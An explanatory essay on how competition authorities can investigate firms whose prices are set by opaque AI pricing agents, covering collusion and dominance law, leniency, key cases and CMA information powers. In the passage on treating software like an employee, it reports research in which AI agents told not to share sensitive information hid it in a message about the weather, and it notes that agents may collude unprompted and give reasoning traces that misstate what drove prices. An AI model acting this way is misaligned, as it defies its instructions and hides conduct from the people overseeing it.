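# Can competition authorities audit firms whose strategy is set by opaque AI systems?

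## How competition investigations work and what an opaque AI system changes

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what firms may do to weaken the competition they face. Public bodies called competition authorities enforce it: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in the UK, the European Commission in the European Union, and the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission in the United States. They developed their methods for firms in which people make the decisions, so somebody knows why a price went up and may have explained it in an email. Firms now leave many of these decisions to software, including AI systems that set prices or rank products. Some of these systems are opaque, meaning that the firm using one cannot give reasons for the system's decisions, even with full access to it. Auditing such a system means establishing what it did, why it did so and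 whether that broke the law, but an authority may find nobody at the firm who can explain the decisions.

### What the authorities police

The UK's Competition Act 1998 is fairly typical. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) that restrict competition, and it separately prohibits abuse of a dominant position (CMA, 2024).

The ban on agreements targets collusion, which is coordination between rivals that keeps prices above the competitive level or otherwise weakens competition. In a cartel, the classic form of collusion, firms secretly agree on prices, limit output, divide up customers or decide in advance who will win a contract. Economists call prices above the competitive level supracompetitive. Rivals can reach such prices without any agreement if each learns that the others punish price cuts. This is tacit collusion, and it is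 not in itself illegal, as the law professors Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) point out in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*.

Abuse of dominance needs only one firm. A company with great market power might drive out a smaller rival, or a dominant online marketplace might rank its own products above better offers from other sellers, a practice called self-preferencing. The CMA's blog post *AI and collusion* (March 2026) cites research by Nikandrova and Parekh in which agents built on language models learned strategies that shut out competitors. But most of the evidence on AI concerns prices and collusion.

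### An ordinary case, step by step

The CMA gets leads on UK cartels from its own market research and from customers, rivals, employees and cartel members themselves. Under its leniency policy, a cartel member that confesses and helps the investigation pays a smaller fine or none. The CMA's *Cartels* (2025) counts nearly 250 leniency applications in twelve years and describes a fairly even balance between cases that began this way and cases the CMA started on its own initiative. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, reports that applications for leniency or immunity started all three UK cartel cases decided in 2025, and two of the European Commission's three. Those numbers are tiny, but they give some idea of what authorities would lose without confessions. A confession requires a person who knows about the conduct,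 whereas a customer can complain after noticing only the prices, so a complaint usually reveals little about their cause.

The CMA can open a formal investigation if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. It normally tells the firms by letter, but in a cartel case it may withhold the letter until officers have arrived at their premises. This precaution is based on the assumption that people at the firm know which files are incriminating.

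In the inspection that follows, officers with a warrant can search premises, copy hard drives and phones, and require anyone present to help them with passwords. They can also demand electronic information stored elsewhere, including in cloud systems, if it is accessible from the building. In a traditional case, officers most want to find evidence of what somebody was thinking, such as a message to a competitor or a note of a meeting.

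The next tool is the information notice, a legally binding demand for documents, data or answers. The CMA can send one to any person, and a document legally includes information recorded in any form, so a pricing log qualifies. The CMA can also ask for information nobody has written down, such as an estimate of market share based on experience, and it can require past or present employees to explain a document they produce. With an opaque system, the log may be easy to hand over, but an honest employee can explain what each column means and still not know why the price rose on a particular day.

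Interviews probably lose the most value when an opaque AI system sets a firm's strategy. The CMA can compel any individual to answer questions relevant to the case. It cannot force a business to give answers that would amount to admitting a breach, but it can ask about facts. The guidance gives the example of asking whether a particular employee attended a particular meeting, but there may have been no meeting if software coordinated the prices.

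When the CMA thinks it has enough evidence, it issues a Statement of Objections setting out its provisional findings. The firms reply, and the CMA then makes its final decision and can fine them up to 10% of annual turnover. A traditional cartel decision uses emails and testimony to show that people reached an understanding. Ezrachi and Stucke describe competition law as viewing illegal conduct through a "human" prism, focused on a meeting of wills between the firms' agents, who are assumed to be directors and employees.

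### Four kinds of system

How much an authority loses at each of these steps depends on the software. It loses very little when a firm uses a fixed repricing rule. Somebody at the firm writes an instruction such as "stay 1% below the cheapest rival, but never sell below cost", and the program follows it. The results can be odd. Ezrachi and Stucke describe a pricing algorithm that raised the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. The results can also be harmful, since even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports. But the authority can still read the rule and see why the program set a given price.

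A learning algorithm starts with a goal, usually profit, and a set of prices to try. It tries them, records what each one earned, and shifts towards those that earned more. Q-learning, a method used in much of the early research, produces a table of numbers. For every situation, such as a particular combination of the sellers' last prices, the table holds an estimate of the long-run profit from each price the algorithm could charge next. An engineer can read every number in the table and still not find anything a lawyer would recognise as a reason. Since 2017, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has discussed the possibility that self-learning algorithms will reach collusive outcomes that nobody programmed.

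A shared pricing tool is software from one supplier that recommends or sets prices for several competing firms. It may use fixed rules or a learning algorithm, and the supplier may understand how it works even if the clients don't. Since March 2026, the CMA has been investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through one such tool, run by the data company CoStar, according to *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* by the law firm TLT.

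The newest kind is the language-model agent. A firm gives a general-purpose language model some market data and an instruction in ordinary English, perhaps just to maximise profit, and the model chooses the prices without needing any practice in that market. Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that the text used to train these models includes textbook accounts of oligopoly, so an agent may, without being prompted, draw on economists' knowledge of how rivals keep prices high. They also considered such deployments too recent to have produced public data at scale, so most of what researchers know about these agents comes from simulations. Language models can write out a reasoning trace before making a decision, which could help an investigator, but a plausible trace need not reflect what actually drove the price.

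### Secrecy, incomprehension and change

People use the word "opaque" for at least three problems that call for different remedies. One is secrecy towards outsiders, where the firm understands its own pricing but keeps the details to itself. Authorities have dealt with this for decades, normally by issuing an information notice.

The problem is harder when the firm itself does not understand its AI system. The firm can hand over everything it has, including the code, and the authority still will not learn why the system made its decisions, because the firm never knew. Stronger powers to demand explanations would not help. The authority has to work out the reasons itself by studying the system's behaviour or internals.

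The third problem is that these systems change. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting, and a supplier may replace the language model behind an agent, so the version that set last spring's prices may no longer exist when investigators ask about them. UK law offers only partial protection, because the duty not to destroy relevant documents applies only to a person who knows or suspects that an investigation is under way or likely. From then on, the CMA expects firms to suspend routine deletion. A firm that overwrote its pricing model every week before it suspected an investigation would not have breached the duty. This seems the most serious of the three problems for an authority, because investigators can test a system they do not understand as long as it still exists.

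### The scenarios of Ezrachi and Stucke

Ezrachi and Stucke divided the roles software can play in collusion into four scenarios that authorities still use. The CMA restated them in March 2026 with slightly different names.

In "classic" collusion, which Ezrachi and Stucke called the Messenger, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out and police the agreement. The CMA's example is a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to keep to the deal. In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors use the same algorithm or data hub, which passes sensitive information between them. Ezrachi and Stucke (2024) argue that prices can rise even when rivals use different hubs, although competition between hubs is commonly assumed to protect customers.

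The Predictable Agent involves no contact between firms. Each firm separately adopts software that reacts predictably to the market, for instance by following a price leader and punishing anyone who undercuts, and this softens competition. In the last scenario, which Ezrachi and Stucke named the Digital Eye and the CMA calls "autonomous, complex AI systems", firms give their systems only a goal such as profit, and the systems learn on their own that coordination is profitable. Researchers also call this autonomous algorithmic collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term for supracompetitive outcomes produced by algorithms that no human designed to collude.

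Ezrachi and Stucke set out what an enforcer could expect to find in each scenario:

| Scenario | Evidence of agreement | Evidence of intent | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Strong | Plays a limited role | Illegal in itself |
| Hub and Spoke | Mixed | Helps to show purpose and likely effect | Illegal in itself, or only after weighing the effects |
| Predictable Agent | None | Can show motive and awareness | Possible, under US rules on unfair competition or the EU ban on abuse of dominance |
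| Digital Eye | None | None | Unclear |

The classification is useful for lawyers, but it sorts cases by what the humans did, which an authority does not know at the start of an investigation. Two prices that rise together are consistent with every row of the table. Emails and interviews normally settle which row applies. If they reveal nothing, the cause may be autonomous systems or a conventional cartel whose members were careful to leave no evidence. The CMA can avoid this problem by using a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing whether any understanding was tacit or explicit.

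### Why leniency and rewards weaken

Leniency works by making each cartel member fear that another will confess first and escape punishment, which gives them all a reason to hurry. The CMA strengthened this incentive in October 2025. Immunity is now guaranteed only to the first firm to come forward before an investigation begins, and a firm that is first but comes forward later is unlikely to get more than 75% off its fine.

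In the same revision, CMA's *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) extended the policy to competitors who exchange their pricing intentions indirectly, including through a supplier that enables them to use a shared algorithm. This seems likely to help with shared pricing tools, because people who work with them have information to disclose. A revenue manager knows what data the firm uploads, and the supplier's engineers know whether the tool mixes it with competitors' data.

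It offers much less where separate AI agents have come to set high prices by themselves. An applicant needs what the guidance calls "a concrete basis to suspect" a cartel, such as a document that plainly indicates one or a witness who alleges one. A manager who sees only a healthy profit margin has no such evidence. The applicant must also genuinely intend to admit to cartel activity if the CMA can establish the facts, and the CMA rejects firms that believe their conduct, even if proven, would not count as a cartel. So a manager who became suspicious, but whose lawyers advised that the conduct was merely tacit collusion, could not honestly apply.

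Rewards for informants have a similar weakness, because even a large reward does nothing if no one at the firm has noticed anything. The CMA pays up to £250,000, an increase from £100,000 that it announced in *Blowing the whistle on cartels*. The United States offers up to 30% of the fine, and A&O Shearman reports a first award of $1 million in January 2026, after a bid-rigging case against an online used-car auction platform. The CMA's *Rewards for information about cartels* (2014) explains that the money is meant for people with inside information, and that a business reporting general concerns about its competitors is highly unlikely to receive any, even with some evidence. With an opaque system, however, the strongest evidence may be the pattern of public prices, which any outsider can collect. Some insiders would still be valuable, for example a data scientist who noticed during testing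 that the agent had stopped undercutting rivals and whose boss said to leave it alone.

Authorities can look for collusion without informants. The CMA reports that it is screening for algorithmic collusion, which means running statistical checks on market data for suspicious patterns. These checks can show the CMA where to look, but it would then have to find out what happened, usually by asking people.

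### Two retailers and three questions

Suppose two online retailers, Alder and Birch, sell the same coffee machine for about £200. In January each hands its pricing to a language-model agent. The agents come from different suppliers. Each can see its own shop's costs and sales and the rival's public prices, and each has the same brief instruction to maximise profit over the year. In April Birch's agent cuts its price to £225. Alder's agent matches it within an hour, and two weeks later both prices are back to their earlier level. By June both shops charge £240, although the wholesale price has not changed. A customer complains to the CMA.

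Officers inspect both firms. They find the instruction to each agent, the suppliers' invoices and emails about margins, but no contact between the two companies. In interviews, the managers truthfully say that they do not know why the prices rose. Alder's supplier replaced the underlying model in May and kept no copy of the old one.

There may be an innocent explanation. Perhaps coffee machines became more popular, or the managers had been charging too little for years and the agents discovered this. But each agent may also have stopped cutting prices because it predicted that the other would punish a cut.

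An audit would first have to establish which prices each agent set, when it set them, what information it used, and which version of the model was running. If the firms kept good logs, auditors could do most of this by checking them carefully.

The authority would then have to ask what drove those prices. Would Alder's agent have charged £240 if Birch's had stayed at £200? Was it responding to demand or to the threat of retaliation? The managers cannot answer these questions, and the authority cannot use the system to answer them for the months before May because the old model is gone.

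Finally, someone has to decide whether the retailers that switched the agents on, or the suppliers that built them, are responsible. Possibly neither is legally liable. In *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions*, a 2025 note for the G7 governments, the OECD found that firms' accountability for autonomous algorithms remains largely unresolved in some jurisdictions because there is no precedent. The CMA warns that suppliers of pricing services can be liable as well as their clients, for example if they base advice to one firm on a rival's confidential data, but Alder's and Birch's suppliers did nothing like that.

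## What the law requires an authority to prove when no person made the decision

Alder's and Birch's managers did not know why their prices rose. Their ignorance would probably defeat a collusion case, because EU, UK and US law all require some kind of understanding between the firms. It would matter much less if Alder were dominant and its software had driven a smaller shop out of business, since most abuses of dominance do not depend on anyone's intentions. An authority therefore needs to know which rule it is enforcing before it decides what an audit should look for.

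### Agreement and concerted practice

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, and the UK's Chapter I prohibition follows it closely. An agreement requires a "concurrence of wills", though it can be informal and unwritten. A concerted practice requires less. In the Dyestuffs case of 1972, the EU Court of Justice defined it as coordination between firms that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, which reproduces a 2016 judgment of the same court, an authority must show that the firms concerted with each other, that they then acted on the market, and that the concertation caused the conduct. The Court presumes the causal link if a firm stays in the market after exchanging information with its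 competitors.

EU case law preserves firms' right to "adapt themselves intelligently" to what rivals do or seem likely to do, and a pricing agent that matches a competitor's price within an hour is arguably doing that. An authority can infer a concerted practice from circumstantial evidence, but only if there is no other plausible explanation. When firms use separate pricing agents, there usually is another explanation, because both systems read the same public prices.

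In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement, often described as a "meeting of minds". Parallel pricing alone does not prove an agreement, so a plaintiff without direct evidence also needs "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. The first two factors prove little in a market with few sellers, because each seller has its own reasons not to start a price war. The authority would therefore need signs of a traditional conspiracy between Alder and Birch, and the inspectors found none.

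Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains why the law does not prohibit tacit collusion. He defines collusion as a scheme in which firms reward each other for keeping prices high and punish each other for cutting them. In his example market, two firms each earn 4 per period if both price high and 2 if both price low, while a firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 6. If the rival responds by pricing low permanently, the undercutter earns 10 over three periods (6, then 2, then 2), whereas it would have earned 12 by keeping its price high.

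Under section 1, the offence lies in how firms arrive at a scheme that sustains high prices, not in the scheme or the prices themselves. In practice, courts look for communication between the firms. Harrington attributes this to the difficulty of knowing what managers are thinking. If one petrol station raises its price and another follows, they may be colluding, or the wholesale price may have gone up for both. Courts also lacked a workable remedy. In 1988, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

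### What users of a shared system are taken to know

Shared software can provide the missing understanding between firms if they know enough about it. Many Lithuanian travel agencies used an online booking system called E-TURAS. In August 2009 its administrator sent a message through the system's internal mail announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply it. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies and the system's owner, Eturas, had broken the law. It reasoned that agencies that didn't object had tacitly agreed to the cap. Some of them said they had never read the message.

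The EU Court held that a national court may presume that an agency took part if the agency knew about the message. But under the presumption of innocence, a court could not infer that knowledge merely because the administrator had sent the message. The authority needed other "objective and consistent indicia", and the agency had to have a realistic chance to rebut them, for instance by showing that it had not opened the message. An agency that did know could still escape liability by objecting to the administrator, reporting the cap to the authorities or systematically giving discounts above 3%.

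The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested a test that would be easier for authorities to meet. According to Bristows' *The unseen risks of e-commerce*, it would let an authority infer that a firm was aware of the message if a "reasonably attentive and prudent economic operator" would have noticed it. The Court instead left the standard of proof to national law, within limits.

Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026) interprets Eturas as shifting attention from what competitors told each other to how the system was designed. That seems a little overstated. The Court said that the technical cap could not establish an agency's participation without evidence that the agency was aware of the message, or other evidence of tacit assent. An audit of the software would have found the cap, but the case against each agency would still have depended on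 whether someone had read the message.

Suppose an agency lets an AI agent handle its messages. The AI opens the notice and lowers the agency's discounts without any employee seeing either step. Logs could prove that the AI processed the notice, but Eturas does not settle whether the agency was therefore "aware" of it.

### One pricing program, two American rulings

Two US appeal courts have considered Cendyn's hotel pricing software. Hotel guests brought both cases, and each court was deciding whether the complaint was good enough to proceed, so neither made findings about how the software worked.

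In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for much of the western United States, ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (full opinion on FindLaw). Hotel guests had sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip over their use of Cendyn's pricing software. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. Their remaining claim was that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel, taken together, restrained trade because prices rose afterwards.

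The court disagreed. Each hotel could still reject the recommendations, even though Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90% of them, and each still had an incentive to take customers from the others. The judges compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that advises several competing hotels. Its advice might lead them all to raise prices without making any of them less willing to compete. Choosing to use the program was not an agreement, even if every hotel knew that its rivals used it.

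The ruling is limited in scope. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court said its analysis might have changed if they had. It also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a third party. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute nevertheless objects that the decision exempts shared pricing software from the usual inquiry into whether an agreement harms competition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

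Three months later, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeal court covering New Jersey, revived a similar claim against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did allege that the software drew on competitors' non-public prices and occupancy figures, and that every hotel understood this. Their complaint said that between 2017 and 2019 occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. That was odd for casinos, which have an extra reason to fill rooms because guests gamble. A Cendyn executive had also publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

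The lower court had wanted more detail on how the algorithm passed information between the hotels. The appeal judges thought this unreasonable, since the guests could not explain proprietary software before they could obtain evidence about it. The ruling helps anyone suing over an opaque system, though the guests will have to prove much more later. Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) says that the ruling arguably creates a split between the appeal courts. Some of the difference comes from the allegations, because the Las Vegas guests had abandoned the claim of an agreement among hotels and had not alleged any pooling of data.

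US agencies have argued for a broader view of what counts as an agreement. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports their view that a proposal for collective action, followed by conduct that accepts it, can be enough. Signing up with a common software provider could count as acceptance. But even this broader view requires someone to make a proposal and someone else to accept it. Alder and Birch bought their agents from different suppliers, and neither was responding to an invitation.

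### Abuse of dominance and the problem of a "plan"

Article 102 of the EU treaty and the UK's Chapter II prohibition forbid a dominant firm to abuse its position. In Hoffmann-La Roche (1979), the EU Court called abuse an objective concept, so the authority judges conduct by its nature and its actual or likely effect on competition. Intent can be useful evidence but is not normally required. If a dominant marketplace's ranking system pushes rivals down the page, the authority does not normally have to prove that anyone at the firm intended this.

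Predatory pricing is a partial exception. A dominant firm sells at a loss until a rival gives up, and it can then raise its prices. The EU Court set out the main test in AKZO (1991), using two measures of cost. Average variable cost is the cost per unit of expenses that rise with output, such as materials. Average total cost also includes a share of fixed expenses such as rent.

Suppose a dominant retailer sells 10,000 kettles a year. Each costs £12 to buy and deliver, and the kettle business has fixed costs of £80,000, or £8 per kettle. Average variable cost is therefore £12 and average total cost is £20.

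| Price | Result at 10,000 sales | Position under AKZO |
|---|---|---|
| £11 | Loses £1 per kettle before any fixed costs | Presumed abusive |
| £16 | Earns £40,000 towards £80,000 of fixed costs | Abusive only if part of a plan to eliminate a competitor |
| £21 | Earns a £10,000 profit | Not predatory under this test |

The Court reasoned that a dominant firm has no interest in charging less than average variable cost except to eliminate competitors. This is less obviously true of a learning algorithm, which has to try unprofitable prices to discover that they are unprofitable. A few scattered days below that cost may be experimentation, but six months, beginning when a new competitor arrived, would be much harder to explain that way. Investigators would need the price history and, ideally, a record of which prices the system set as experiments.

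At a price of £16, the authority has to prove a plan. AKZO, a chemicals company, had threatened to undercut a small British rival unless the rival withdrew from part of the market, so the Commission had evidence from people and documents. With an AI system, the easiest plan to prove would still be a human one, such as an instruction to keep prices low until a named competitor leaves. A language model might also write something similar in its reasoning trace. It is less clear whether that would count as the firm's plan, especially if the trace does not reflect what drove the price.

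A court could instead define a plan by how the system's strategy works. To test whether £16 made sense only if the rival would leave, investigators could run the system in a simulated market where the rival can never exit and see whether it still set the price at £16. If it raised the price to £21, that would suggest the low price was an investment in driving the rival out. This definition seems to fit the test's purpose, but it would stretch the ordinary meaning of "plan". Investigators would also need to recalculate costs if the price cut increased sales. At 20,000 kettles a year, fixed costs fall to £4 each and average total cost to £16, so a price of £16 would no longer be below average total cost.

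### Intent in US monopoly cases, prosecutions and fines

Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation and attempts to monopolise. To prove an attempt, a plaintiff must show anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success, as the Supreme Court held in Spectrum Sports (1993). Courts often infer the intent from the conduct. That inference is weaker when no person chose the conduct, as when a manager asked for higher profits and the software found an exclusionary way to get them.

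Completed monopolisation does not require the specific intent that attempted monopolisation does. Judge Learned Hand explained in the Alcoa case of 1945 that "no monopolist monopolizes unconscious of what he is doing". A firm whose strategy is set by an opaque AI system might be the first to monopolise without knowing it.

Criminal cases depend even more on what a person intended or agreed. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence, and the UK's cartel offence applies to an individual who agrees with others to make a prohibited arrangement. A prosecutor therefore seems unlikely to secure a conviction on the basis of autonomous pricing alone.

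The European Commission and the CMA can find an infringement and order a firm to end it without proving fault, but they can fine the firm only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Under EU case law, a firm acts intentionally if it cannot have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive, even if it did not know that it was breaking the law.

Negligence is probably the more useful idea for opaque systems, because an authority can look for it in ordinary company records. These may show whether the firm tested the agent before using it and whether anyone followed up warnings. The CMA has advised firms to scrutinise their pricing tools and, where they use language models, to consider stress-testing the prompts and adding explicit instructions not to collude. A firm that ignored this advice would find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the risk. At a June 2026 panel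 summarised in the Competition Law Association's *When Codes Collude* (2026), a CMA official said that firms using pricing algorithms may break the law whether or not they intend to.

### Treating the software like an employee

There is a good case for holding firms liable for what their software does. A company is already liable for the acts of an employee authorised to act for it, even if senior managers didn't know about them. The company also chooses whether to use the AI system, sets its goal and keeps the profits. If delegating a decision to a machine removed liability, firms would have a reason to avoid understanding their own systems. The Third Circuit quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that if "a guy named Bob" may not collect competitors' confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

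But the comparison can also help Alder. If Bob works for Alder and only checks Birch's website every morning before choosing a price, he has not made an agreement with Birch. If Alder's AI agent does the same and is treated like Bob, Alder is responsible only for lawful conduct. Attribution settles who is liable for an infringement, but the authority still has to prove that one occurred.

Communication between the agents would matter a great deal. The CMA describes research in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information, learned to hide it in an innocuous message about the weather. If two firms' pricing agents did this, an authority could identify contact between them. The remaining question would be whether each firm was responsible for its agent's messages.

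What an authority must prove might depend on whether a court sees the AI agent as an employee or an outside contractor. In VM Remonts (2016), a Latvian case about one subcontractor that drafted bids for several competitors, the EU Court held that a firm is liable for an independent service provider's conduct only if it directed or controlled the provider, if it knew of the anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them, or if it could have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. A firm that rents an agent from a supplier could try to rely on this rule, but its argument would be weak if it wrote the agent's instructions and could switch the agent off at any time.

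### Harrington's proposal to ban certain algorithms

Harrington accepts that separate learning algorithms can collude lawfully under section 1. He proposes changing the law to prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not anyone had communicated. His reason is that an authority can in principle examine a pricing algorithm's strategy, which it can't do with a strategy in a manager's head.

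Researchers would look for properties of pricing rules that may indicate collusion by running learning algorithms in simulated markets. They would compare the rules that emerged under collusion with those that emerged under competition, then test how banning the suspicious ones affected prices. One candidate might be responding to a small price cut with a much deeper cut that is temporarily unprofitable. An authority could then check for a banned property by reading the code or by feeding the algorithm chosen inputs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) note in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a clear, checkable property could support an outright ban, while a less certain one would require assessing each case in its market.

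Competitive and collusive rules can look alike. Matching a competitor's price cut, for example, may be a punishment or an attempt to keep customers. A ban could therefore be so broad that it catches useful algorithms or so narrow that it misses harmful ones. Hartline and colleagues construct an example in which one seller manipulates another's fairly ordinary learning algorithm into charging high prices, which benefits both sellers. An authority that examined only the manipulated algorithm might find no punishment strategy to prohibit.

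Opacity is a further problem because Harrington's argument works best when investigators can read the strategy, as they can with a small pricing table. An investigator who has a language model's weights cannot tell from them what it will do when a rival cuts its price, so in practice the authority would have to rely on testing. At the Competition Law Association's panel, the lawyer Nissim Massarano was sceptical of mandatory "coding for compliance" for this reason and because of the cost. The economist Gytautas Karklius argued that AI makes the analysis more complex without changing the economics of tacit collusion, and saw no strong reason for wholesale reform. But he also said that algorithms may make it easier for firms to settle on a high price, notice deviations and punish them. If so, an exemption that did limited harm when people set prices could do much more harm when algorithms set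 them.

A rule about the information a pricing algorithm uses might be easier to enforce than one about its strategy. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that, when sellers update their prices at different times, collusive outcomes depend strongly on the information the algorithms use to set prices. An authority could check whether an agent receives its rival's latest price much more easily than it could decide why the agent reacted to it. But withholding that price could also weaken competition, because an agent that cannot see a rival's price cannot deliberately undercut it. Hartline and colleagues would instead judge sellers by their regret, calculated from sales data. San Francisco has gone further by banning automated rent-setting for homes, and some US states have passed laws on pricing algorithms.

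### Acting without proving an infringement

The CMA can already act without proving any agreement or understanding between firms. In a market investigation, it examines whether features of a market, including firms' conduct, harm competition, and it can order changes if they do.

The UK used this power against coordination well before the current concern about AI. In 2014 the Competition Commission, a predecessor of the CMA, concluded that the structure of the cement market and the conduct of the three largest producers were helping them to coordinate. It did not need to find a cartel before ordering the sale of a cement plant to create a new competitor. It also restricted the publication of market data and the use of general price-announcement letters, both of which made rivals' behaviour easier to predict.

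The equivalent for coffee machines might be to limit how quickly Alder's and Birch's agents can react to each other, or to delay their access to each other's prices. The CMA would still need evidence that the agents' interaction, rather than stronger demand, was keeping prices high, and that the remedy was proportionate. So it could need much the same audit, although it would not have to prove what anybody knew. Market investigations are slow and do not lead to fines for past conduct. Customers who had paid £240 would also have no infringement decision to base a damages claim on.

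## Powers to obtain data, code and live demonstrations

Whichever legal route the CMA took against Alder and Birch, it would need evidence of how their agents behaved, and the firms and their suppliers hold most of it. Authorities can compel people to hand over a great deal, but legislators designed most of these powers for paper files and human witnesses. A power to collect records does not necessarily include a power to make a system produce something new. This matters with an opaque system because the most useful fact, such as the price Alder's agent would have set if Birch's had stayed at £200, may not be in any record.

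### How far each power reaches

The least intrusive powers cover documents and raw data that already exist. The documents would include Alder's instruction to its agent and its contract with the supplier. The data would include every price the agent set, when it set it, and the information it had about costs and rivals' prices at that moment. A demand for code and models goes further, and might cover the software around the agent and the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. An authority may also be able to make staff explain any of this.

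Other powers require a firm to create evidence. An authority might tell Alder to run April's market data through the agent again and record the prices it chooses. The authority might also specify a test and pick the inputs itself, including situations that never arose. The most intrusive power would require Alder to change its live conduct, perhaps by hiding Birch's price from the agent for two weeks while real customers are shopping.

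The table compares the main regimes. "No express power" means that the legislation does not clearly grant the power, although a firm could still agree to a request. The last column covers changes made to gather evidence, not orders to stop illegal conduct.

| Regime | Existing documents, data, code and models | Explanations from staff | New outputs | Specified tests | Changes to live conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
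| UK Competition Act 1998 | Yes | Yes, from any individual | Estimates and unwritten information | No express power | No express power |
| UK digital markets regime | Yes | Yes, from individuals in the UK | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Regulation 1/2003 | Yes | During inspections; other interviews need consent | Answers and compiled data | No express power | No express power |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Yes, including algorithms | During inspections; other interviews need consent | Explanations of data and algorithms | Information about testing, but no express power to order a new test | No express power |
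| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, including algorithms | During inspections; other interviews need consent | Explanations of data and algorithms | Explanations of testing, but no express power to order a new test | No express power |
| US civil investigative demand | Yes | Yes, including sworn testimony | Written answers | No express power before a lawsuit | No express power |
| US section 6(b) order | Usually as part of a written report | In writing, from the company | Special reports | No express power | No express power |

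### Ordinary UK powers

Section 26 of the Competition Act lets the CMA demand documents and information that it specifies or describes by category. If a pricing log counts as a document, a model file arguably does too, in which case the CMA could demand a copy and try running it on its own computers.

That could work well for a small learning algorithm if the firm has kept the code and the table of values. It would not work for Alder, which rents access to a language model and has never held a copy. The supplier holds the current version, but the CMA would also need the software that fed the agent its prices and costs, and probably expensive hardware. The people who already run the system could carry out the test much more easily, but section 26 does not clearly let the CMA make them do so.

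### Section 69 and the firms it covers

The CMA does have that power in one part of its work, the separate regime that the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* created for the most powerful technology firms. The CMA can designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The firm or its corporate group must also have turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The CMA's first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search service and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms.

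Section 69 of the Act, in force since 1 January 2025, lets the CMA require information by notice. A notice can require the recipient to "obtain or generate information", to keep information it would otherwise discard, to perform a specified demonstration or test, or to vary its usual conduct towards some or all of its users. The government's explanatory notes to the Act give the example of a firm demonstrating how an algorithm operates, or running field trials of it and reporting the results. The CMA can choose the input data and the parameters.

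Section 69 applies to any "person", subject to limits on reaching people abroad, though most of the examples in the notes involve designated firms. The main limit is that the information must be relevant to one of the CMA's digital markets functions, which include deciding whether to designate a firm and checking whether a designated firm is following its rules. For example, if the CMA were deciding whether to designate a large online marketplace where Alder sells coffee machines, it could require Alder to test its pricing agent, provided the result would help with that decision. But it could not use section 69 just to find out whether Alder and Birch were colluding.

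So the power suits self-preferencing much better than collusion. If a designated marketplace seemed to be pushing rival sellers down its rankings, the CMA could order it to rank the same products again with the sellers' identities changed. But the regime doesn't cover two medium-sized retailers with parallel prices, even if their agents are just as opaque.

### Supervision, outside experts and preservation

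A firm that runs its own test has reason to run it badly, for example by using an old version of the system or reporting only some of the results. To guard against this, the Act gives the CMA a power of access. The CMA can use it only against a designated firm or one under investigation for a breach, and only after the firm has failed to comply with an information notice or to help an outside expert properly. The CMA can then supervise the test remotely or at the firm's premises with the firm's engineers present. It can also require a designated firm to name a senior manager responsible for complying with a notice, and can penalise that manager if the firm does not comply.

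The CMA may lack the expertise to judge a test, so the Act also provides for reports by "skilled persons". The CMA can appoint an expert itself or tell the firm to appoint one whom the CMA approves, and it can make the firm pay. The explanatory notes give an accounting firm, a management consultancy and a software engineer as examples. The firm and anyone connected to it must give the expert reasonable help. This power covers only designated firms and firms under investigation for a breach or possible designation, so again the CMA could not impose a report on Alder in an ordinary cartel case.

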